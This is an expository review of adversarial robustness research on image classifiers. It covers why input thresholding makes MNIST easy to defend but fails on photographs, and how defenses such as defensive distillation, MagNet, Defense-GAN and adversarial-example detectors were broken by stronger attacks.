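The two networks started from different random weights, so their agreement suggests that training on this data tends to produce this solution, though two training runs are a small sample. Tramèr and colleagues asked why, if such a simple robust representation exists, adversarial training needs so much effort to find it.

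### Thresholding without adversarial training

If thresholding accounts for the challenge network's robustness, an ordinary network with thresholded inputs should do almost as well. Several groups have tried this or something close to it. Tramèr and colleagues thresholded the inputs of a standard convolutional network and attacked it with an iterated form of FGSM. Chen and colleagues used 100 steps of BPDA to attack the ordinarily trained network that Mądry's group had released, both as it was and after further training on thresholded digits. Schott and colleagues trained and tested their own network on thresholded digits, and counted an attack on a digit as successful if any of their many methods worked. Mądry and colleagues tried to build the features they had found into a network by hand.

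| Source | Network | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Ordinary, thresholded inputs | One iterated attack | At least 88.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Ordinary, retrained on thresholded digits | BPDA, 100 steps | 80.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Ordinary, thresholding added afterwards | BPDA, 100 steps | 75.4% |
| Schott and colleagues | Trained on thresholded digits | Best of many attacks on each digit | 64% |
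| Mądry and colleagues | Learned features copied by hand | PGD | 0% |

The first four results are for ε = 0.3. At that budget, the ordinary networks of Chen and colleagues and of Schott and colleagues both fell to 0% accuracy without thresholding, while the adversarially trained challenge network kept 88.0% under the best attack. Thresholding barely reduced accuracy on clean digits. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, adding it to the finished network lowered accuracy from 99.17% to 98.76%, and retraining raised it to 99.09%.

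### Why the results differ

Much of the spread probably comes from the attacks. Schott and colleagues trained a network and reported its accuracy under each attack separately. Adversarial examples transferred from other models left its accuracy at 85%. PGD reduced it to 70%, the strongest single attack to 67%, and all the attacks together to 64%. If they had run only the transfer attacks, their result would have looked much like the one from Tramèr and colleagues.

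Schott and colleagues also adapted their attacks to the defense. A thresholded network's output depends only on which side of the cut-off each pixel falls, so after each successful attack they set every pixel either back to its original value or to exactly 0.5. This shrinks the change without altering the prediction, and can bring a change that was too large within the allowed limit.

Tramèr and colleagues ran only one type of attack and did not explain how they got gradients past the rounding step. They must have had some way to do it, because the attack raised the error rate to 11.4%, and without a gradient to follow, the rate would have stayed near its clean level. But a poor substitute gradient would weaken the attack, so their figure is the least reliable of the four as an estimate of robust accuracy.

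Differences between the attacks don't fully explain the gap between the other two groups. Under PGD, Schott and colleagues' network kept 70% accuracy and Chen and colleagues' retrained network kept 80.9%. To compute gradients, Schott and colleagues treated the rounding as if it changed nothing, while Chen and colleagues replaced it with a smooth S-shaped curve. That curve slopes upwards everywhere and PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so both methods should push the pixels in much the same directions.

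Differences in the networks and their training are more likely causes. One group used four convolutional layers and trained on thresholded digits. The other used Mądry's architecture, which has two convolutional layers, and started from weights trained on ordinary digits. Chen and colleagues gained 5.5 percentage points from retraining alone. Nobody seems to have run the same set of attacks on all of these networks, so we can't separate the effects using the published results.

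The hand-built network is the hardest case to explain, because Schmidt and colleagues did something very similar and it worked. They replaced the first layer with two fixed filters, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)), which are the pair from the example above when ε = 0.3. They set ε to 0.1 and trained the rest of the network in the ordinary way. At a budget of 0.1, this gave nearly the best robustness then known.

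One difference is the budget, since Mądry's group used 0.3. It may also matter that rounding discards every change that stays on one side of the cut-off, whereas a ReLU filter passes on any change above it. Nothing in ordinary training specifically favours subtracting one filter's output from the other's in the later layers, so the attacker may still have been able to alter the ink. ReLU filters also leave PGD a usable gradient above the cut-off, so the attack on the hand-built network may have been stronger than the attacks on rounded inputs. Mądry and colleagues explained the failure in two sentences and gave neither the filter values nor the attack settings.

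### How much of the robustness does thresholding explain?

Schott and colleagues concluded that the adversarially trained network performs "not much better than simple input binarization". Whether that is fair depends on the measure. At ε = 0.3, the budget used in training, their attacks left 88% accuracy on the adversarially trained network and 64% on the thresholded one. But the change needed to fool each network on half of the digits was 0.34 for both, so the advantage of adversarial training had vanished only slightly beyond the training budget.

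Within that budget, adversarial training does seem to add some robustness beyond what rounding provides. Rounding can't help with the 47 or so pixels that an attacker can flip, so a network that keeps 88% accuracy has probably also learned to tolerate ragged strokes. Chen and colleagues found that thresholding the inputs of Mądry's robust network raised its accuracy under a 100-step attack from 92.7% to 97.3%. Further adversarial training on thresholded digits then lowered it to 92.9%. It is odd that extra training against attacks would make a network less robust, so the 97.3% may partly reflect an attack that worked badly on the combination of thresholding and Mądry's network.

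For smaller budgets, thresholding makes it possible to do without attacks and prove robustness directly. If $n$ pixels of a digit can flip, the attacker can produce at most $2^n$ different thresholded images, and a computer can run the classifier on every one of them. Chen and colleagues did this for the robust network with two-valued inputs:

| ε | Digits proved robust | Digits with too many combinations to check |
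|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.10 | 96.4% | 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 69.0% | 29.2% |
| 0.20 | 25.0% | 74.4% |
| 0.30 | 4.3% | 95.7% |

At ε = 0.1, this simple count covered more digits than the best previous proof, which used a much more elaborate method and covered 94.2%. Chen and colleagues gave up on a digit when it had more than about 34 million combinations at the larger budgets, or about a billion at the smaller ones. A digit with 47 pixels free to flip has about 140 trillion combinations. The low figure at 0.3 therefore reflects the limits of the check, and the evidence for thresholding at that budget still comes from failed attacks.

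### Making the digits less black and white

The experiments so far changed the classifier, but in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) changed the digits. They blurred each image, then set each pixel to the brighter of its original and blurred values. This gave the white strokes a grey halo but left the digits easy to read. They also made a version with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1. On each version, they trained one network normally and another with PGD at ε = 0.3, then tested the PGD-trained one with a 40-step attack.

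The normally trained networks were about equally accurate on every version, so blurring did not make the digits harder to recognise. Robust accuracy fell substantially as the halos widened. On the rounded digits, the adversarially trained network was almost as accurate under attack as on clean images. Results from a method that proves robustness also differed between versions. Its guarantees meant that the error rate under attack could still be as high as 3.0% on the rounded digits and 37.7% on the originals.

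Ding and colleagues considered two other explanations. An attacker can only raise a pixel at 0 and only lower one at 1, so black-and-white images leave less room for changes. But when they let the attack push pixels outside the range from 0 to 1, the results hardly changed. Black-and-white digits from different classes are also further apart, which might make them easier to tell apart under attack. To test this, they reduced the contrast of the rounded and original digits until the average distance between classes matched that of the most blurred set. The attack then failed to change 98.5% of predictions on the rounded digits, 94.9% on the originals and 89.6% on the blurred ones.

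They did not settle on a cause, but this order follows from the cut-off argument. Reducing the contrast moved the rounded pixels to about 0.1 and 0.9, still too far from 0.5 for a change of 0.3 to carry them across. Blurring put pixels in the middle of the range, where a change of that size can carry them across the cut-off.

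## Why does thresholding not work on natural images?

A single cut-off works on MNIST because few pixels lie near it. In photographs, pixel values cover the whole range from dark to bright, so rounding them all to 0 or 1 destroys much of the image. Using more levels preserves the image, but then an attacker can push most pixels across a boundary between levels. Researchers have tested this directly, and have also asked whether other differences between digits and photographs matter as much.

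### Rounding photographs to a few levels

Chen and colleagues tested a more general form of thresholding, which Xu and colleagues had proposed as part of a defense called feature squeezing. It rounds each pixel value $x$ to the nearest of $k$ evenly spaced levels:

$$T(x)=\frac{\lfloor (k-1)x+0.5\rfloor}{k-1}$$

With $k=2$, the rounding is the MNIST threshold. With $k=8$, the levels are 0, 1/7, 2/7, ..., 1. In a colour image, the rounding applies to the red, green and blue values separately, so two levels allow eight colours and eight levels allow 512.

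Chen and colleagues attacked the rounded networks with BPDA. Their smooth stand-in for the rounding was a weighted average of all the levels $c_1,\dots,c_k$, in which nearer levels count for more:

$$g(x)=\frac{\sum_t c_t\,e^{-\alpha|x-c_t|}}{\sum_t e^{-\alpha|x-c_t|}}$$

A larger α brings this average closer to true rounding.

Besides MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing, and GTSRB, which consists of photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The table gives results for ordinarily trained networks with rounding added afterwards. Each cell shows accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under attack.

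| Dataset | Budget | No rounding | Two levels | Eight levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.2% / 0% | 98.8% / 75.4% | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 91.2% / 0% | 77.2% / 38.1% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 95.0% / 4.2% | 38.3% / 18.1% | 83.7% / 9.1% |
| GTSRB | 8/255 | 97.4% / 7.8% | 61.9% / 32.1% | 95.1% / 18.3% |
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 94.5% / 27.5% | 50.8% / 24.4% | 88.1% / 30.8% |

The budgets differ too much to compare the rows directly. On CIFAR-10 the attacker had a quarter of the usual budget, and on ImageNet the attack took only one step, so the photograph results would be worse under a standard test. Rounding to two levels ruined accuracy on clean photographs, and rounding to eight gave little protection even against these weaker attacks. Fashion-MNIST falls between MNIST and photographs. Rounding helped, but it lowered clean accuracy by 14 points and left the network far less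 robust than on MNIST, even though the attacker had only a third of the MNIST budget.

Retraining on the rounded images recovered some of the loss. A CIFAR-10 network retrained on two-level images had 80.4% clean accuracy and 46.4% under attack. An adversarially trained network without rounding did about as well under attack (45.5%) and better on clean images (87.3%), even though its attacker had four times the budget.

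Adding rounding to already adversarially trained networks changed little on most datasets. With 32 levels, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.5% to 47.2%. With 16 levels, it rose from 74.3% to 75.7% on the traffic signs. On ImageNet, eight levels raised it from 5.2% to 12.9% at a budget of 4/255, but the network still misclassified most images under attack. On Fashion-MNIST, two levels lowered it from 71.5% to 66.5%.

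### Choosing colours to fit the data

Evenly spaced levels don't depend on where the pixel values lie. Suppose every image had a single pixel, with a value near 0.6 for one class and near 1 for the other. Rounding to 0 or 1 would turn both classes into 1, whereas rounding to 0.6 or 1 would keep them apart.

Chen and colleagues therefore built codebooks, lists of allowed pixel values (codewords) taken from the training images. One method picks the most common colour, discards all pixels within a set distance of it, and repeats until it has $k$ codewords. Another, called k-medoids, searches for the $k$ colours that minimise the total distance between pixels and their nearest codewords.

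Fitted codewords helped on Fashion-MNIST, where k-medoids raised the retrained network's accuracy under attack from 41.4% to 51.5%. They didn't help on CIFAR-10. A network retrained with ten fitted colours had 81.6% clean accuracy and 43.4% under attack, about the same as with the eight colours produced by two evenly spaced levels per colour channel.

Thresholding does not work on CIFAR-10 because the colours do not form clearly separate clusters. Chen and colleagues found no such clusters among the roughly 4 million distinct colours in the training images. Their first method for choosing replacement colours mostly picked shades of grey, which are common in photographs but poor substitutes for strong colours.

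### Why more levels give less protection

Codewords have to be far apart to resist an attack and close together to represent the image. For evenly spaced levels, the conflict is simple to calculate. With $k$ levels there are $k-1$ boundaries, and an attacker with budget ε can push a value across a boundary if it lies within ε of it. If pixel values were spread evenly over the range, a budget of 8/255 would have these effects:

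| Levels | Gap between levels, out of 255 | Values the attacker can push to another level | Clean CIFAR-10 accuracy, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 255 | 6% | 38.3% |
| 8 | 36 | 44% | 83.7% |
| 16 | 17 | 94% | 92.7% |
| 32 | 8 | 100% | 94.4% |

By the time there are enough levels for the network to work properly, the attacker can alter nearly every value.

Chen and colleagues also worked out when rounding is certain to help. They modelled images as a few true colours, at least a distance Γ apart, with noise added to each pixel. A pixel always rounds to the right codeword if the noise, the error in the codeword and the attacker's change add up to no more than Γ/2. In their model the noise is at most Γ/8 and the codeword error at most Γ/16, so the attacker can change a pixel by up to 5Γ/16 and it will still round correctly.

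For black and white pixels, Γ is 1, so this allows a budget of 0.31, just above the usual MNIST budget. For photographs with a budget of 8/255, the true colours would have to be at least 26 levels apart, and every pixel would have to lie within about three levels of one of them, which is impossible in an image with any gradual shading.

The same reasoning extends the proof that Chen and colleagues used on thresholded digits to any set of codewords. For each pixel, they list the codewords that the attacker could make it round to:

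$$C(x)=\{c:\ |x-c|<|x-c^*|+2\varepsilon\}$$

where $c^*$ is the codeword nearest to $x$. They then run the classifier on every combination of listed codewords. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a standard statistical bound turns the 96.4% proved for the test digits into about 95% for new digits from the same source, with 99% confidence. The median CIFAR-10 image, with 300 codewords, has about $300^{276}$ combinations, a number with 684 digits. That rules out checking them all, though it doesn't prove that any of them fools the classifier.

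Where pixels can flip also matters, not just how many. If CIFAR-10's values were evenly spread, an attacker with a budget of 2/255 could flip about 48 of an image's 3,072 values when they are thresholded to two levels. That is close to the 47 pixels that can flip in a typical MNIST digit at ε = 0.3. The real number is probably somewhat higher, because CIFAR-10's values are more concentrated in the middle of the range. Yet the attack lowered the retrained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 34 points and the retrained MNIST network's by only 18. Flips on a digit are confined to the edges of strokes, but in a photograph they can occur wherever the brightness is near the middle of the range, including across a smooth area such as the sky, where the attacker can use them to draw a new pattern.

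### How much training data does robustness need?

Rounding might fail on photographs because the training sets are too small for any method to succeed. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* compares two artificial datasets, one with continuous pixel values and one with only two values. Both are easy to classify without an attacker, but training a robust classifier takes far more examples on one than on the other.

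**Continuous values.** In the Gaussian model, each image has $d$ values and a label $y$ of +1 or −1. A hidden pattern θ* defines the classes, and each image is

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \text{noise}$$

The pattern's values have a typical size of 1, and the noise in each value is independent, with a standard deviation σ of up to a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. When $d$ is large, the label is therefore hard to predict from any single value but can be predicted well from all of them together. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one training example is enough for 99% accuracy on clean images. The classifier uses that example, multiplied by its label, as its weights $w$, and predicts the sign of $\sum_i w_i x_i$.

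An attacker can shift that sum by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. If the weights are the average of $n$ labelled examples, each weight contains an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. With few examples these errors are much larger than the pattern itself, so the attacker can shift the sum by roughly $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$. The correct signal is about $d$. To keep the signal larger than the attack, $n$ must exceed roughly $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which at the highest noise level is proportional to

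$$\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

They also proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, any classifier's error under attack is close to 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Even the best estimate of the pattern is then small at every pixel, so the attacker can subtract it from the images of one class and add it to those of the other. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has seen only the training examples.

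In the Bernoulli model, every pixel is −1 or +1 and matches the class pattern with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$, where τ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$. One example is again enough to classify clean images, but a linear classifier still needs on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to resist even small attacks. A classifier that thresholds first needs only one, because thresholding undoes every attack with a budget below half the pixel range.

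Thresholding can't do the same in the Gaussian model because many pixels lie close to any cut-off. The lower bound also applies to every classifier, including those that threshold their inputs. The theory therefore explains how two datasets can be equally easy to classify while one is much harder to classify robustly.

The experiments on real images mostly agree with this. On MNIST, fixed thresholding filters greatly reduced the number of training digits needed for good robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, similar filters made no significant difference. Schmidt and colleagues also used SVHN, a much larger dataset with over 600,000 training photographs of house numbers. They did not report thresholding there, but clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

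The gap in robustness between training and test images was also large on CIFAR-10, though small on MNIST. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of test images. The network could make robust predictions on photographs, but much of that robustness didn't carry over to new images.

We can't calculate from these results how many photographs would be enough, because the theory leaves its constants unspecified and real photographs have structure that the Gaussian model lacks. Schmidt and colleagues note that a method with useful prior knowledge about images could need fewer examples than their bound suggests.

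### Making photographs more like digits

If the pixel values are what makes MNIST easy, pushing the pixels of photographs towards 0 and 1 should make photographs easier too. Ding and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, as a counterpart to their blurring of MNIST. They saturated each pixel with the formula

$$\hat x=\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac12$$

At $p=2$ the image is unchanged. Higher values of $p$ push pixels towards 0 or 1, until at infinity every pixel is one or the other, and values below 2 pull them towards grey. For each version, one network was trained ordinarily and one adversarially, and the adversarially trained network was attacked with PGD at 8/255.

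| Saturation $p$ | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Infinity | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

At $p=8$ the photographs were nearly as easy to classify as before, but robust accuracy rose by 35 points. The labels, the network, and the number of images and pixels stayed the same. On MNIST, the heaviest blurring lowered robust accuracy from 95.1% to 83.1%. Changing the pixel values therefore had a large effect on robust accuracy in both directions.

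The attacker in this experiment changed the images after they had been saturated, so the result doesn't show that saturation would work as a defense. A real attacker changes the original photograph, and saturation can then magnify the change. With $p=8$, if the attacker brightens a mid-grey pixel by 8/255, saturation increases that change to 0.25, eight times as much.

It makes a very large difference whether the images are rounded before or after the attack. Chen and colleagues also trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 images with two levels per colour. Its clean accuracy was 78.4%, close to the 80.0% in the table's last row. But their attacker acted before the rounding, and accuracy under attack was 38.3% instead of 79.7%. The networks and attacks weren't identical, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 41 points. MNIST is unusual because its images are nearly two-valued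 before any attack.

Ding and colleagues also used their MNIST settings to train networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and on a version that kept only the outlines, drawn in black and white. The outlines were harder to recognise, with 88.3% accuracy after ordinary training compared with 92.7% for the full images. But they were much easier to defend, with 86.6% accuracy under attack compared with 65.3%. A dataset can therefore be harder than MNIST for ordinary classification and still have the property that makes MNIST easy to defend.

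Smaller changes to the images also affect robustness. When Ding and colleagues brightened or darkened CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary accuracy barely changed but robust accuracy varied widely. A robustness score can therefore depend on the exposure of the photographs as well as on the training method.

### Are large images harder to defend?

An MNIST digit has 784 values, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and ImageNet photographs have many more. Some researchers suspected that the larger number of values alone made photographs harder to defend. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) examined this idea mathematically in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*

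Their starting point is a fact about high-dimensional geometry. If a set fills half of a high-dimensional cube, nearly every point of the cube is within a short distance of it, compared with the width of the cube. Now take a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible images. The images outside that region form a set of this kind, so most images in the class should be close to one that the classifier labels differently. For the L2 norm, Shafahi and colleagues proved that a random image from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within distance ε with probability at least

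$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Here $U$ measures how concentrated the class is. It is 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible images, and grows as the class is confined to a smaller part of them.

Real images are extremely concentrated, which makes the bound weak. If the images in a class always keep 700 of their 784 pixels within some fixed tenth of the range, then $U$ is at least $10^{700}$, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 16. For comparison, changing every MNIST pixel by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of only 8.4. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the related objection that arguments of this type depend on most points in a high-dimensional region lying near its boundary, and fail if natural images all lie near the centre.

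Shafahi and colleagues themselves concluded that the data distribution matters more than dimension, and used enlarged MNIST digits as an example. Suppose we enlarge a digit by replacing each pixel with a block of $b\times b$ identical pixels. With $b=8$, the digit grows from 784 pixels to 50,176. A classifier for the large digits can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for the small ones. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no block average does either, so the large digits are at least as easy to defend as the small ones in the L-infinity norm. In the L2 norm, the large-digit classifier can withstand changes $b$ times as large as the small-digit classifier can.

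This also helps to interpret the $\sqrt d$ in the Gaussian model, where each added value has its own unknown part of the pattern and its own noise. Enlarging a digit adds pixels but nothing new to learn. Photographs are somewhere in between, since neighbouring pixels are similar but not identical.

### Does it matter what the classifier has to recognise?

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in their tasks as well as their pixels, and the task alone can affect robustness. Ding and colleagues give an example of two tasks on completely random images. A perfect classifier exists for both, but only the first task allows it to be reasonably robust. In the first task, the label depends only on whether the first pixel is brighter than 0.5, and an attacker with ε = 0.1 can change the prediction on 20% of images. In the second, the label depends on whether the average brightness is above 0.5. The attacker can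 then shift every pixel a little in the same direction, which changes the prediction on at least 97% of images with 784 pixels.

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on real images. They blended each MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph in equal parts, then trained some networks to recognise the digit and others the object. They trained 20 networks per task for each of three architectures. They then attacked the networks with FGSM at budgets from 0 to 0.3 and compared how quickly accuracy fell relative to each network's clean accuracy.

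The digit networks were more robust than the object networks on the same kind of blended image, except in some tests after one pass through the training data. Networks trained on blended images were generally less robust than those trained on plain digits or plain photographs. Kunhardt and colleagues concluded that both the images and the task affect robustness.

The blending complicates this conclusion because it halves the contrast of both pictures. A change of 0.1 to the blend is as large, relative to the digit, as a change of 0.2 to the original, which could account for much of the drop. The digits also keep a sharp contrast of 0.5 between ink and background. Many objects in photographs lacked such contrast even before blending, so the digit task may be easier partly because its pixel differences are larger. The results are also weak evidence of how robust a defended network could become,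 since the attack used a single step and none of the networks had adversarial training.

### Which explanation fits best?

Ding's saturation experiment is the strongest evidence that pixel values matter, because it changed only those values. Dimension is the weakest explanation, since enlarging a digit doesn't make it harder to defend.

Sample size clearly matters too, but its effect depends on the pixel values. As Ding and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 networks wider, robust accuracy rose from 32% to 90% on the training images but only from 35% to 43% on the test images, with a slightly higher test value at an intermediate width. More training images helped, and the benefit hadn't levelled off even with the whole training set, whereas on MNIST it levelled off at about 27,000 digits. But saturating the CIFAR-10 images also raised test robustness with no extra images, as the two-valued model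 of Schmidt and colleagues would suggest. Photographs seem to need more training data for robustness largely because of how their pixel values are distributed.

Class separation is at most part of the reason. Almost any two natural images differ by nearly the full range at some pixel, so an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 can't turn one into the other. Overlap between classes therefore doesn't make robustness impossible on the images in the dataset. Ding and colleagues measured Euclidean distances instead and found that datasets with more widely separated classes tended to be more robust. But versions of MNIST with the same distances between classes still differed in robustness.

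Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a further, partial explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that ordinary networks learn to use patterns in the data that predict the class well but that small changes can disrupt. Rounding each pixel to one of two values would remove many such patterns. It lowered a retrained network's clean accuracy by 15 points on CIFAR-10 but by almost nothing on MNIST. Rounding preserves the shape of a digit's strokes, which determines its class, but removes some of the information a network uses to classify a photograph.

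### The best results on natural images

Adversarial training, not rounding, has made photograph classifiers much more robust since 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The best CIFAR-10 model had 75.3% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network. The best ImageNet model had about 62% against perturbations of up to 4/255. These figures come from one leaderboard, and the CIFAR-10 models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models elsewhere may have done better.

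Robust models still classify clean photographs less accurately than ordinary models do. The record CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of clean images correctly, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5%. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models averaged 77.9% on clean images, against 91.0% for the best ordinary one. Bunzel points out that part of this kind of gap comes from comparing different architectures. With similar architectures, the average drop across all the models was about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on ImageNet. The small MNIST network of 2017 lost less than one point of clean accuracy and was 88% accurate under attack, with perturbations allowed to be nearly ten times as large as those for the CIFAR-10 record.

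## Which other defenses looked strong on MNIST, and what happened to them?

Adversarial training lost about half its robust accuracy between MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the remaining robustness was real. Few other defenses of the period did as well. Of seventeen others whose evidence came wholly or partly from MNIST, eleven were broken on MNIST itself when attacked properly. They had looked strong because their original tests used weak attacks, not because of the dataset. Three made digits clearly harder to attack but did little for photographs, so MNIST was a misleading test for them. One, Defense-GAN, had little evidence from datasets harder than MNIST. The other two, a detector based on dropout and a defense called thermometer encoding, fit none of these descriptions well.

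These are well-known cases, not a random sample, and some could fit in more than one group. The eleven include every defense that an informed attacker could beat on MNIST with little extra effort, even if it also did badly on photographs.

### The attack behind most of the defeats

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed an attack that later researchers used against many of these defenses. It searches for the smallest change that makes a network give a chosen wrong label $t$:

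$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\ 0\Big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$. The second term is zero once $t$ has the highest score, and the attack tries many values of $c$ to find the best balance between the two terms. The attack has no limit on the size of its changes, so it nearly always succeeds, and a defense helps only if it makes the average L2 length of the changes needed much larger than for an ordinary network. That average was 1.4 to 2.1 for ordinary MNIST networks and about 0.2 to 0.6 for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, depending on the network and on how the researchers chose the wrong label.

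### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was meant to make a network's output change more slowly as the image changes. A classifier's last step, called softmax, turns its scores into probabilities, and a constant $T$, the temperature, makes those probabilities more or less extreme:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network at a high temperature and used it to relabel the training images with probabilities, such as 80% seven and 20% one. They then trained a second network of the same size on those labels at the same temperature, and set its temperature back to 1 after training.

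Against an attack that changes a few pixels at a time to reach a chosen wrong label, defensive distillation cut the success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. A follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), reported that FGSM with ε = 0.3 succeeded on 88.03% of digits against an ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% against a distilled one.

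Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, worked out why the attacks had failed. A network trained at $T=100$ learns to produce scores about 100 times larger than usual, which cancels out the division by $T$. When the network is used after training, the scores are no longer divided by $T$, so they stay that large. Suppose an ordinary network gives two classes scores of 5 and 2, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 95% and 5%. With scores of 500 and 200, the second probability is about $10^{-130}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient also rounds to zero, so it gives the attack no information about how to change the image.

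Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by $T$ again before computing gradients and made two smaller changes to the attack. The attack then made the network output the chosen label for 96.4% of digits, changing about 36 pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, the same attack succeeded on 86% of digits and changed about 45 pixels, so distillation had provided no protection against it. Their longer paper reported success on every image, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, in the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms. FGSM still failed against distilled networks after the same correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

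Testing on photographs would not have exposed this defense, because the original attack failed on CIFAR-10 too. Only a better attack could do that.

### Defenses that clean the image first

Meng and Chen proposed MagNet in 2017. It uses autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress ordinary images and rebuild them. An autoencoder trained on clean digits should fail to reproduce adversarial changes, so MagNet rejects an image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. Otherwise, it passes the rebuilt version to the classifier. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random. Meng and Chen claimed robustness only against attackers who did not have the autoencoders' weights.

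Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked MagNet under that threat model. They trained their own 32 autoencoders, made adversarial examples designed to fool all of them at once, and tested these examples on the defender's version. The attack produced the chosen label for 99% of MNIST digits and 100% of CIFAR-10 images, with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network.

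They also broke two other defenses by running the standard attack on the defended network. One, APE-GAN, cleans images with a network trained on adversarial examples. The other adds random noise to the training images and caps the signals inside the network. The attack succeeded every time on both datasets. On average, APE-GAN's cleaning step moved adversarial examples further from the original images.

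Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the autoencoder with a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image that resembles the training data. To classify an image $x$, the defense looks for

$$z^*=\arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

and gives the classifier $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. If the generator can draw only clean digits, the adversarial noise should disappear. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points.

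Four MNIST classifiers with this protection kept 92% to 99% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Because the attack had no limit on how much it could change an image, accuracy this high was a warning sign of gradient masking. The attack had to trace gradients back through all 200 steps of the search, and Athalye and colleagues suspected that this had made the gradients useless.

They searched directly over $z$ and found that the generator could itself draw an adversarial digit close to every test digit they tried. The changes were about 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network. If the defense always found the closest image that its generator could draw, it would leave these digits unaltered and accuracy would be zero. But its search is imprecise, and it often replaced them with images that the classifier got right. A BPDA attack on the actual defense lowered accuracy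 to 55%, so some of the remaining robustness came from this imprecise search.

There was little evidence that Defense-GAN worked on harder images. Under black-box FGSM with ε = 0.3, accuracy was 88% to 94% on MNIST but only 37% to 59% on Fashion-MNIST, although people also find the clothes hard to recognise with perturbations that large. In an appendix, Samangouei and colleagues also tested the defense on photographs of faces. Classifiers that sorted the faces by gender kept 75% to 82% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, but the task has only two classes and the attack had the same weakness as before.

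The Defense-GAN paper made no claim about CIFAR-10. PixelDefend uses nearly the same idea with a different kind of generative model. Its paper claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9%. Of the seventeen defenses, Defense-GAN therefore comes closest to being one that nobody tried on anything harder than MNIST. It could also count as one that failed on MNIST, since its accuracy there fell to 55%.

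### The ten detectors

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such methods from seven papers. Seven of the ten had been supported by results on MNIST, and the other three came from work on photographs. Carlini and Wagner first ran an attack that ignored the detector, then one designed to evade it.

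**Trained detectors.** Two methods trained a network to recognise adversarial examples. One added an eleventh class to the digit classifier, and the other used a separate network. Both caught about 98% of adversarial digits when the attacker ignored the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can treat it and the classifier as one network with eleven outputs, and look for a change that produces the wrong digit without triggering the eleventh output. This worked every time, with changes only 10% to 13% larger than when the attacker ignored the detector.

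These two methods came with no claims about CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner tested them on that dataset, the methods had to reject 40% of clean photographs to catch 70% of adversarial examples, even though the attacker was ignoring the detector. A test on photographs would have shown that both methods were weak, without a stronger attack.

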